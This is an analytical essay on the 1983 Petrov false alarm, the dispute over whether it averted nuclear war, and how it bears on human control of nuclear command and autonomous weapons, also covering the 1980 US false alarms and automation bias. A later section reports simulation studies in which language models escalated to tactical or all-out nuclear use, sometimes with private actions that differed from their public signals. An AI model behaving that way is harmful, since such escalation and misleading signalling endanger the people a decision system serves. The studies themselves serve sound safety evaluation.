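# The Petrov false alarm of 1983 as an argument for human judgment over automation

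## What happened at Serpukhov-15, and did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system that monitored American missile fields reported five missiles in flight. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre, judged the report false, and the United States had in fact launched nothing. The story became public in the 1990s, and journalists and peace organisations have since called Petrov the man who saved the world.

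Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology, and others cite the case as a reason to keep people involved in decisions to launch nuclear weapons and to kill. The computer wrongly reported an attack with high confidence, and Petrov, though unsure, correctly judged it a false alarm. How strongly the case supports that conclusion depends partly on what he did that night and partly on what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack. Most accounts agree on the outline of the night but disagree sharply about the likely consequences of a confirmation.

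### The warning system and the autumn of 1983

Early warning means detecting a missile attack by satellite or radar before the warheads arrive. The Soviet Union began with radar, and by 1979 it had early-warning radars at six sites around its borders. These radars could not detect a warhead until it rose above the horizon. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that this left Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes to decide what to do. A satellite could detect the heat of a rocket engine within a minute or so of launch, which might extend the time to 30 minutes, about the whole flight of an intercontinental missile.

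The satellite system was called Oko, Russian for "eye". Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Pavel Podvig, a Russian analyst of nuclear forces. His *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) explains that each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit from which it could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day, so four satellites could keep a continuous watch. The designers planned for nine, so that several would cover the same area at once and sunlight would be less likely to blind them all. Seven were working by the middle of 1982, the year the military formally accepted the system into service.

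Oko had a poor record by then. Until 1983 each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and Podvig counts 11 of 31 satellites destroyed that way. Software faults continued after 1982. The satellites sent their images directly to Serpukhov-15, a control station about 70 km southwest of Moscow, where computers searched them for launches.

Tensions were high in 1983. In March President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a missile defence programme. NATO was preparing to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany, within a few minutes' flight of Soviet targets, and on 1 September Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and by 1983 the Soviet leader, had ordered the KGB to look for signs of an American first strike, an effort known as Operation RYAN. Oleg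 Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, later said in an interview that he had met no KGB colleague who believed in such a strike, yet all of them reported signs of one because they had orders to. Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism*, a page on a website about Petrov, reproduces the interview.

### The night of 25–26 September

The fullest account of the false alarm is in *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race by David Hoffman, who had interviewed Petrov for the *Washington Post* in 1999. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) draws on the book. Petrov began a twelve-hour shift on the evening of 25 September. The first hours were quiet, but shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "launch" in red letters. The computer rated the warning's reliability as high.

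In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov said he sat staring at the screen for a few seconds. About a minute later the siren went off again for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". No rule set how long he could think before reporting, but he knew that every second he took left his leaders with less time.

Petrov had little to check the warning against. A group of operators who also watched the American missile fields told him they had detected no missiles. They were probably using the smaller telescopes that, according to Podvig, gave Oko's staff a wider view of the Earth in visible and infrared light. But Petrov told the BBC that these operators were a support service and that the protocol required the decision to be based on the computer's output.

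Petrov gave several reasons for disbelieving the alarm:

- Five missiles were too few. His training had taught him to expect a first strike of hundreds, large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that he later called this his main reason.
- He did not fully trust the satellites, which were new.
- The warning had come through too cleanly. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer confirmed it, and he doubted that a real one could have done so under those conditions.
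- Nothing else confirmed it. The operators saw no missiles, and neither did the ground radars.

The radars could not have helped Petrov much when he made his decision. Missiles from the American interior would not have risen above the radar horizon for at least another ten minutes, so the screens would have been empty whether or not the attack was real. The lack of radar detections became evidence only later, during the wait.

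Petrov was not certain the alarm was false. He told the BBC that the odds were 50-50. He said the same to Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, and added that he did not want to be the one responsible for a third world war. At even odds, the evidence alone might have led him to report either way, but he was also weighing the consequences of each possible mistake.

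Petrov then called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right.

In some accounts, Petrov made no call. The Association of World Citizens, a peace group in San Francisco, wrote on its award plaque, which Bright Star Sound reproduces, that he kept his composure "instead of alerting command headquarters". Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". The BBC's article opens by saying that he decided not to report the launches, then quotes him on the call he made. These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, since he called to report a false alarm, not an attack. Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he called "two minutes later", but it is unclear what he was counting from. If it was the first siren, he may have decided before all five warnings were in, and the small number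 of missiles would then have confirmed his judgment more than it formed it.

Accounts also differ on whether judging the alarm was Petrov's job. Forden and colleagues say that his centre was supposed to validate satellite warnings before they went to the main early-warning command centre. The strongest objection comes from PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from a Russian research institute that rests largely on correspondence with a retired lieutenant general, Vasily Lata. In this account, the duty officer only had to pass the alarm on, and the main centre analysed it by comparing it with data from other sensors. Petrov's own description falls between the two. He said that the decision was his, but that under the protocol he was supposed to take it from the computer. If so, he was formally responsible for the decision but was expected to use little judgment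 in making it.

### What set off the alarm

Oko's designers had tried to prevent this kind of error. Sunlight reflected from clouds is bright in the infrared and can look like a rocket's exhaust. The satellites therefore viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, along the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Forden and colleagues think that the sensors also used a narrow band of infrared, around either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, in which hot exhaust glows strongly while the water vapour and carbon dioxide in cold air absorb light. Stray sunlight from near the edge of the Earth had to cross a long stretch of the lower atmosphere, which dimmed it. The same air delayed detection by hiding a missile until it had climbed at least 10 km.

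In their reconstruction, one of the satellites, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit over northern Europe, where it was night. When the siren sounded, a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a major missile field in Montana, continued to the sun. Any high clouds over Malmstrom would have been above most of the light-absorbing air. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors and sent a far stronger beam into the sensor. The computer counted another launch each time a new cloud caught the light.

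The sources agree that sunlight caused the alarm. Petrov told Shuster that a six-month investigation had reached that conclusion, and he compared the effect to a child playing with a pocket mirror. Podvig also attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflected sunlight. The evidence for clouds over Malmstrom is weaker. Forden and colleagues inferred them from orbital geometry, call the inference a guess, and cite no weather record. Some of their figures also needed correcting. They give Oko nine satellites in 1983 and a highest altitude of about 32,000 km, but in a later history Podvig writes that the system reached nine only in 1987 and puts the top of the orbit at about 39,700 km.

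Forden and colleagues find some support for their explanation in what the Soviet Union did next. In 1984 it placed an early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays over one spot on the Earth. From above the eastern Atlantic, this satellite watched the same missile fields from a second direction, so a reflection that dazzled one sensor would be unlikely to dazzle the other. The launch fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it. By Podvig's account, the Soviet Union had registered that orbital position in 1981, two years before the alarm, and a fixed satellite also compensated for the frequent failures of the others.

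### Petrov's treatment and the spread of the story

According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, Petrov's superiors questioned him intensely and at first praised him. He said they promised him a reward, which never came. Instead he received a reprimand over paperwork, which he told the BBC was for mistakes in the logbook. The army moved him to another post. He retired early and later had a nervous breakdown. Petrov believed that the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and the scientists behind the system, and that the investigators had looked for a scapegoat.

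PIR Center gives another reason for his departure, saying that the army discharged him for disclosing the night's events without permission. Its article cites no document for this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the dates. Petrov left the service in 1984 and said that he kept silent for ten years. The same article dates the first public mention of the incident to 1993, in an interview with Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces. If the army did discharge Petrov for a disclosure, it must have been an earlier one that nobody has described.

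Wider coverage began in 1998, and the story became exaggerated as it spread. CBS News' *Man Honored For Averting Nuke War* cites an article of that year in the Russian magazine *Vlast* for the claim that Petrov had less than 20 minutes to decide whether to launch missiles in retaliation, but he had no power to make that decision. Petrov did little to encourage the exaggeration. "Foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism," he said in a 2004 interview that Russia Matters quotes.

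PIR Center, however, finds signs of embellishment in Petrov's interviews. In some he said that the rules forbade him to use the other operators' reports, and in others that those reports helped him decide. These statements could both be true, since the reports may have swayed him despite the rules. He also described a red button at his post, under a sealed cap and with no wires attached, but Lata says that Serpukhov-15 never had one. These are fair reasons for caution about details that come only from Petrov, but they don't cast doubt on the central facts, which Votintsev made public before Petrov was giving interviews.

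### Would the Soviet Union have fired?

Petrov prevented a nuclear war only if a false report from his centre could have started one. That depends on when the Soviet Union planned to fire its missiles.

Under launch on warning, a country fires once its sensors indicate an attack, before anything has exploded. Under launch under attack, it waits for the first explosions, then fires its surviving missiles while the rest of the attack is still landing. Under deep second strike, it absorbs the whole attack before retaliating with what is left. Only launch on warning allows a false alarm to cause a war by itself, because the other two policies wait for explosions, which a false alarm doesn't produce.

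Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading expert on nuclear command and control, considered the Petrov incident the closest the world had come to accidental nuclear war. In an interview that Bright Star Sound quotes, he described the whole Soviet system, not only its leaders, as "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it". He believed that Soviet strategy was to fire as soon as possible after indications of an attack. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general who knew Andropov well, worried that the leadership might strike first because it expected to be struck.

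Podvig disagrees. He told Korducki that any launch alert went up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could neither stop it nor approve a response. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," Podvig said. There were three levels of assessment above Petrov's command: the headquarters of the early-warning army, the headquarters of the Air Defence Forces, and the General Staff. If all of them had believed the alarm, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order later. The leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving the launch order.

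*Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) makes the case for this reading of Soviet plans. Western observers had inferred a policy of launch on warning from the new warning network they saw in the 1970s and from heavy spending on land-based missiles. An attack could easily destroy those missiles, so it seemed that they had to be fired early or lost. Podvig points out that the network was poorly suited to launch on warning. Its radars left gaps to the north and northwest, and its satellites could not see missiles launched from submarines. It could detect a massive attack, which was its task, but it could not reliably detect anything smaller. Soviet planners also expected a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days before any nuclear war, in which they could raise the alert level and protect their forces.

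This side of the argument is better documented than Blair's, because it rests on what the Soviet Union built, while his rests mostly on the mood of its leaders. But it proves less than Podvig's remark to Korducki suggests. In 2003 Podvig wrote that launch on warning was never the *primary* Soviet option, but also that Russia was technically able to launch within minutes, which leaves it as a secondary option. In 2000 he, Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous" and described the launch authority arrangements of the time as unclear. They were also more tentative about the automatic alert, treating it as a possibility suggested by Petrov's recollection that the General Staff was calling him for information. The point about a "period of tensions" can support either side, because Soviet leaders in September 1983 could well have thought that they were already in one.

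The Russian government has taken a firmer position than Podvig. On 19 January 2006, the day Petrov received an award at the United Nations in New York, Russia's mission there issued a statement that no one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war. The mission said that a decision to use nuclear weapons required confirmation from several systems, such as ground radars, satellites and intelligence reports. This was certainly the intention. Podvig (1994) explains that satellites and radars were meant to back each other up because they work on different physical principles and would rarely fail together. But he adds that the Soviet Union never finished its radar network and so could not follow this principle strictly, which made the satellites more important. Intelligence reports were also a doubtful safeguard, because KGB officers were then reporting signs of an attack they did not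 believe in.

PIR Center's account goes furthest, calling the incident "an ordinary routine moment". Lata told its author that Oko was still in trial operation and not yet connected to the chain of decision. If so, the alarm could hardly have led to a nuclear strike. Lata's account conflicts with Podvig, who says the system was on combat duty from 1982, and with Forden and colleagues, who say the Soviet Union had brought it into strategic command and control in 1983, before the alarm. Formal acceptance does not settle the matter, though, because the Soviet military had accepted Oko for limited service in 1978, a year when it never had more than two working satellites. Lata may be describing how far officers relied on the system in practice.

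Petrov probably lowered a risk of launch that was already fairly small, and it is unlikely that his report alone prevented one. For a launch to happen, several headquarters would have had to believe in a five-missile attack that made no military sense, and the leadership would have had to fire before radar could confirm it, apparently against its own preferred plan. But if Petrov had confirmed the attack, as he believed his colleagues would have done, the officers above him would have had a person backing up the computer's warning and less time to doubt it. They might have issued the preliminary command or raised the alert level of their forces, and it is hard to say how the Americans would have interpreted that.

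Podvig, despite his scepticism, thinks Petrov deserves the praise. Oko's designers were proud that computers, not people, made the assessment, and Podvig told Korducki that contradicting those computers to a superior officer took "courage and guts". Petrov did not know what the General Staff would do with his report, and outsiders still do not know how high the alarm went that night, whether anyone above Petrov had already dismissed it, or whether Andropov heard of it before morning.

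## How does the argument from Petrov to human control of weapons work?

Paul Scharre tells Petrov's story near the start of *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. Scharre served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and later led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on such weapons. He asks what a machine would have done in Petrov's place, and answers that it would have followed its program without understanding the consequences.

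Scharre makes the argument again in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He says an automated system could not have considered the wider context, including whether a new satellite network deserved trust or whether an attack with five missiles made sense. Nor would it have known that a mistake would kill a great many people. Scharre also counts the ground radars' empty screens among Petrov's reasons, although they proved nothing at that stage.

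### The premises and two recent versions

Scharre does not set the argument out formally, but it seems to run as follows:

1. No designer can foresee every situation that a system will meet.
2. A machine applies its rules whether or not they fit the situation.
3. A person can see that the rules do not fit, and can grasp what is at stake.
4. Some errors, such as a nuclear launch, cannot be undone.
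5. So a person must decide.

The conclusion is that a human should be in the loop, meaning that the system cannot take the action until a person approves it. Few people would deny that designers fail to anticipate some situations or that a nuclear launch is irreversible. The disagreement is mostly about how machines behave when their rules do not fit the situation, and how reliably people notice the mismatch.

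*How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a Brookings commentary, argues that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the day might have started a nuclear war in each of three Cold War crises, including Petrov's false alarm. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet positions, but he chose a naval quarantine and private diplomacy. In November 1983, NATO loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft during an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union responded by readying real ones. Leonard Perroots, an American general, advised his superiors not to answer in kind.

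Unlike Scharre's machine, the one in this version fails because it has learned the conventional wisdom too well, which is a more natural worry about systems that learn from examples. But people had learned the conventional wisdom too. Kennedy overruled a roomful of human advisers, and Brookings accepts that a different officer in Petrov's place would probably have misread the five missiles, perhaps as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. If so, having a human on duty was not enough, and the Soviet Union was lucky that the officer was Petrov. The commentary also grants that very good AI might have chosen restraint, perhaps more reliably than some humans.

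Vladimir Putin cited the Petrov case on 1 October 2026 at the annual meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum. Mamrov (2026), in *Putin, Speaking of AI in the Army, Recalls the Feat of the Soviet Missile Officer Petrov*, quotes him as saying that any algorithm would have treated the alert as an unambiguous reason to retaliate, for which he used the Russian military term for launch on warning. Life.ru's *Man Against the Algorithm* (2026) reports that he conceded that people cannot match a machine's speed but credited them with intuition and an ability to make unobvious decisions that turn out to be the only right ones. He also expected algorithms to take on more responsibility as they develop, in both military and civilian uses.

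Putin's claim is hard to reconcile with the Russian government's 2006 statement that a launch needed confirmation from several systems. On that account, an algorithm that followed Soviet procedure would have waited for the radars rather than retaliate on a satellite alert alone. Even without that statement, "any algorithm" is too strong, because a program that required confirmation from a second sensor, or that gave little weight to very small attacks, would not have treated the alert as Putin described.

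### Could a program have reasoned as Petrov did?

Petrov's main reason, that five missiles were too few, was an inference, though Putin speaks of intuition and Scharre of a funny feeling in Petrov's gut. A programmer can write that inference using Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift the odds. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that when the siren sounds, the odds are 10 to 1 that the attack is real. A real attack would appear as five missiles only 1 time in 100, because an attacker would nearly always send far more. A fault in the system would appear as five missiles 9 times in 10. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of those two chances:

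10 × (0.01 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.11, or odds of 1 to 9

The chance of a real attack falls from about 91% to 10%, and the program reports a false alarm, as Petrov did.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 1 in 100 chance that a real attack would appear as five missiles. If the enemy had begun to plan small strikes meant to kill the leadership, and that chance were 20 in 100, the odds of a real attack would be 10 × (0.20 ÷ 0.90), or about 2.2 to 1, which is a probability of about 69%. Petrov's own estimate that night was 50-50. With the same starting odds, that estimate implies a 9 in 100 chance that a real attack would appear as five missiles, so he may have trusted the rule about small attacks less than most retellings imply.

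A program could also take account of the stakes, at least crudely. Its designers could set it to confirm an attack only above some very high probability, because a wrong confirmation might start a war. Petrov did something similar when he found the evidence evenly balanced and decided by weighing the consequences of each mistake. The program could withhold confirmation in this way without understanding anything about death or war.

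Scharre is therefore right that a machine would have done what its programmers told it to do, but its response would have depended on whether anyone had thought to include the rule about small attacks, and on who would notice if the rule stopped being true. The Soviet military knew the rule, since Petrov learned it in training. Yet Oko's computer rated the warning as highly reliable, apparently because it checked whether each launch looked real but not whether the attack as a whole made sense.

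Noticing that a rule has gone out of date is harder. The Pershing II missiles due to arrive in West Germany gave Soviet planners new reason to fear a small, sudden strike on the leadership. An officer who followed the news might have revised his expectations, while a program would have kept using the figure of 1 in 100 until someone changed it. But an officer can also keep following an outdated rule. If the Americans had really planned a five-missile strike, Petrov's training would have led him to dismiss the warning.

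### Does the premise about machines hold for current AI?

Large language models learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing and do not follow a fixed list of rules. When Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, she raised this point and suggested that a model trained on writing about the stakes could reason about why a country might or might not send only five missiles.

Scharre replied that a model might reach Petrov's judgment, but he doubted it would do so reliably. Nobody has data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like, and AI systems often do badly in situations unlike those in their training. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but they have no such way to test a system that predicts nuclear attacks. If the system reported a 70% chance of an attack, its explanation might not reflect how it arrived at that figure. Scharre also cited Operation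 RYAN, which relied on bogus data because the KGB rewarded its officers for sending in reports.

These are good reasons not to let such a system decide, but several also apply to people. Petrov had never seen a surprise attack, and nobody could have tested him on a real one. RYAN went wrong because of the people who supplied its data. Scharre's remaining reason for preferring a person is that humans understand the moral stakes. He does see a use for AI in making the case that an alarm is false. It could suggest other explanations, such as a training tape or the launch of a research rocket, and the officer would still decide.

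*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence on how language models behave in nuclear crises. In its simulations, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They moved at the same time. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each option had a numerical score, but the models received only its description. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a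 more extreme one and told only the side that had made the move.

The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level. A model's game against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
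| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident mechanism escalated a less extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which crossed the threshold for tactical use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

The study's best-known figure, 95%, is used for two different results. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses it for nuclear signalling, while Payne, quoted in the release, uses it for tactical nuclear use. In his paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and at least one side reached the level for tactical use in 95% of games. Each figure represents 20 of 21 games, and both can be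 correct.

However, the count for tactical use includes every action with a score of 450 or more, and two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats to attack cities rather than attacks. A game could therefore be counted even if neither side struck a target, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on how often the models used nuclear weapons against each other.

Payne did not test false alarms. In the scenario that most resembles Petrov's situation, Payne told each model that it had credible evidence of a coming nuclear attack and that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Petrov's achievement was to doubt a warning, which this prompt left little room to do. No humans played the same games, so the results do not show that people would have been more restrained. They do show that the same model can be cautious or aggressive depending on whether it faces a deadline, as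 Petrov did.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that the language of the prompt could affect whether a model launched a nuclear strike. It tested several models, some newer than Payne's, in three scenarios in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs of each combination. In the "desperate" scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of the English runs and 43% of the Japanese ones. In the "balanced" scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language, although it had rarely crossed the nuclear threshold in Payne's open-ended games.

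A fixed list of rules would at least give the same answer in Japanese as in English. The premise that a machine applies its rules regardless of the circumstances is therefore mostly wrong for current models, but Scharre's doubt about reliability looks well founded.

Researchers continue to widen this kind of testing. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. But how readily a model launches reveals little about whether it can recognise a false warning. A direct test would give a model many real and false warnings, along with the sort of background knowledge that Petrov had, and count how often it mistook false warnings for real ones and real ones for false. The testers would have to disguise the resemblance to the 1983 incident, because language models have been trained on accounts of it and could recall the right answer.

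### Do people reliably do what Petrov did?

Petrov is famous because his story ended well. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before his false alarm, Korean Air Lines Flight 007 strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet officers ordered a fighter to shoot it down, and all 269 people on board died. Humans made that decision with the chance to ask whether the intruder was really hostile, and their mistake was also irreversible.

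Someone who accepts the argument from Petrov could reply that those officers were deciding about one aircraft, and that people take more care when a mistake could destroy their country. This is plausible, but there is little historical evidence to test it, because if an officer had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about it. Payne makes a similar point about the belief that a taboo prevents leaders from using nuclear weapons. The only crises we can study ended without their use, so the taboo may be weaker than it looks.

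Flight 007 shows that the argument needs a stronger premise about people, though it does not show that a machine would have done better, since an automatic system with orders to destroy intruders would presumably have fired too. To conclude that a person must decide, one has to believe that people see when the rules do not fit, and that they do so often enough to justify the delay and mistakes they add. Petrov himself thought his colleagues would have confirmed the attack, and people tend to trust a machine's output over other evidence (automation bias).

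### From nuclear launch to the battlefield

Most of *Army of None* is about conventional weapons, where hesitation has different consequences. If Petrov had wrongly dismissed a real attack, the Soviet Union would have lost some minutes of warning but probably kept enough weapons to retaliate. A warship that waits for a person to approve each shot at incoming missiles may sink. In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Scharre said that at least 30 countries had defensive systems with automatic modes for such situations. He accepts that people cannot approve each shot in those cases.

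The harder case is a weapon that attacks people and might one day make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Soldiers misidentify targets, and some commit war crimes. If a machine killed fewer civilians, requiring a human to approve every attack could lead to more deaths. Scharre reports this argument and compares it to the hope that self-driving cars will reduce road deaths. Petrov's case does not refute it, because he corrected a machine that was wrong. A human check does good only if people prevent more harm by correcting the machine's mistakes than they cause by overruling it when it is right.

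Scharre replies that some decisions are hard to automate because they depend on context. A machine might become better than a person at telling whether a man in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake. Judging whether a man with a rifle is an enemy fighter is harder to automate, because in some places civilians carry rifles for protection against bandits.

Scharre also tells a story from Afghanistan that closely resembles the argument from Petrov. A girl of five or six walked around his sniper team's position with some goats and radioed reports on the team to the Taliban. He reads the laws of war to mean that she was taking part in the fighting, so the soldiers could lawfully have shot her, but none of them suggested it. Scharre says that a machine programmed to obey the laws of war would have killed her.

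That last step does not follow. The laws of war limit whom a soldier may kill, but they do not require a soldier to kill everyone who is unprotected. A machine could obey them and still hold its fire, and its designers could forbid it to shoot small children. As with the five missiles, the worry is about cases the designers did not think of. In battle, though, designers can learn from such cases. Militaries can collect thousands of images, test a weapon against them, and compare its mistakes with those of soldiers. Nobody can do this for a surprise nuclear attack. Scharre's own test is that automation suits tasks with good data and a clear measure of success. By that test, the case for a human is stronger in nuclear command than in much of conventional war.

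Other critics of autonomous weapons hold that it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Petrov's story gives this view little support, since it favors human control only because the warning system made an error.

Scharre's position falls between banning autonomous weapons and allowing their free use. He thinks they may be acceptable for some tasks, such as attacking submarines, since a large metal object under the sea is not a hospital or a school. But he wants people to control escalation and any use of nuclear weapons. He worries that militaries will remove people from decisions to keep up with rivals that have become faster by doing so. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them sooner. Stock exchanges halt trading when automated traders cause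 a sudden fall in prices, but no one can halt a war that way.

Petrov's case applies best to conventional weapons when a small mistake could start or widen a war. At the Carnegie Council, Scharre described how China had seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The United States protested, and China apologised and returned it. Scharre asked what a robotic warship should do if someone tried to board it after an enemy had jammed its communications. A ship programmed to defend itself might open fire, and its designers would have had to make that choice long before anyone knew who was boarding or why.

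## Does a human in the loop make nuclear command safe?

Petrov was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he said they were lucky he was on shift that night. He thought his colleagues would have reported an attack because, as he told the BBC, they were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders.

If Petrov was right that another officer would have acted differently, the case shows the value of his judgment, not of simply having a person at the post. But he was guessing, and another officer would have had the same training about large first strikes and heard the same operators report that they saw no missiles. Other false alarms better show how ordinary crews respond, and two of the best documented happened in the United States three years earlier.

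### The American false alarms of June 1980

In 1980 four American command centres watched for a missile attack. The main one was NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, which received data from every warning satellite and radar. It sent its analysis to the Pentagon, a reserve centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. These three centres also received data directly from the sensors that would detect submarine-launched missiles, so their officers could compare it with NORAD's figures.

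*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs what happened from declassified documents. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC called NORAD and learned that it had no sign of a launch, according to one of Podvig's main sources, an investigation by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*). SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display soon cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard.

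At 2:31 SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes later the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a conference call with the other centres, a routine step taken 1,500 to 2,000 times a year. NORAD judged the warning false about a minute into the call, and by the senators' account every command post agreed. Yet ten minutes after the call began, the duty officer raised it to a level that could bring in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended 33 minutes after the first false reading.

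Technicians then tried to reproduce the fault, and on 6 June it came back, possibly because of their efforts. SAC's display showed about 2,000 missiles, and its crews started their engines again. NORAD formally rejected the warning within four minutes, but SAC stayed on alert for another 13. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo (U.S. Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) that a software change made after the first alarm was supposed to recognise a repeat but had not done so immediately.

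The cause was a computer chip that cost 47 cents. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the circuits worked. The number should have been zero, but the chip inserted 2s at random. That explains most of the readings, but not a display of six missiles on 6 June or one of 9,000 during a six-second glitch in late May.

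Petrov's main reason for doubt would not have helped these officers, because 2,000 missiles is a plausible size for a first strike. But they had better evidence than he did. Their displays did not match, the numbers changed erratically, and the sensors had detected nothing. The officers noticed this and apparently drew the right conclusion, but they kept following their procedures.

Podvig concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". He finds no good reason for either conference call on 3 June, or for SAC to send crews to their aircraft on 6 June, when everyone knew the system was producing errors. American procedures assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and that assumption shaped both the checklists and the judgment that was supposed to correct them. He adds that if the display had shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI system,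 a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its answer.

Brown was more confident. He told Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would contain them, as quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. According to Time, he wrote in his memo that there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer data. Nobody took one, and a commander can reverse an order to start engines, but an adversary may notice such preparations and respond. After an earlier American false alarm, in November 1979, Soviet leaders complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of such errors. Two alarms, neither during a direct confrontation, are also weak evidence that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable step.

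### Automation bias

Kania (2018) uses Petrov's story to warn about automation bias in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*. She writes that having a person only "notionally" in the loop is not enough, because automation tends to make people's decisions worse. Her examples include the American Patriot air defence system, whose operators trusted it too much and shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

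Another of her examples, the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, fits less well. In 1988 its crew shot down an Iranian airliner, and Kania attributes this to their faith in the ship's targeting system. But the US Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They expected an attack and misread the data. A human in the loop can therefore misread a correct machine as well as believe one that is wrong.

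An undergraduate thesis tested automation bias in a situation much like Petrov's by putting 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, participants had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

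Some participants had only the indicators. The others also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system trained on military data, though the experimenter had written it. One group received reliable assessments throughout the practice crises, while another once received an absurdly high estimate in a low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

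Without an adviser, 8.8% of participants launched, compared with 31.4% with the reliable adviser and 9.1% with the one that had failed during practice. Seeing a single failure seems to have removed the adviser's effect, which suggests that letting crews watch their system fail in training could be a simple remedy.

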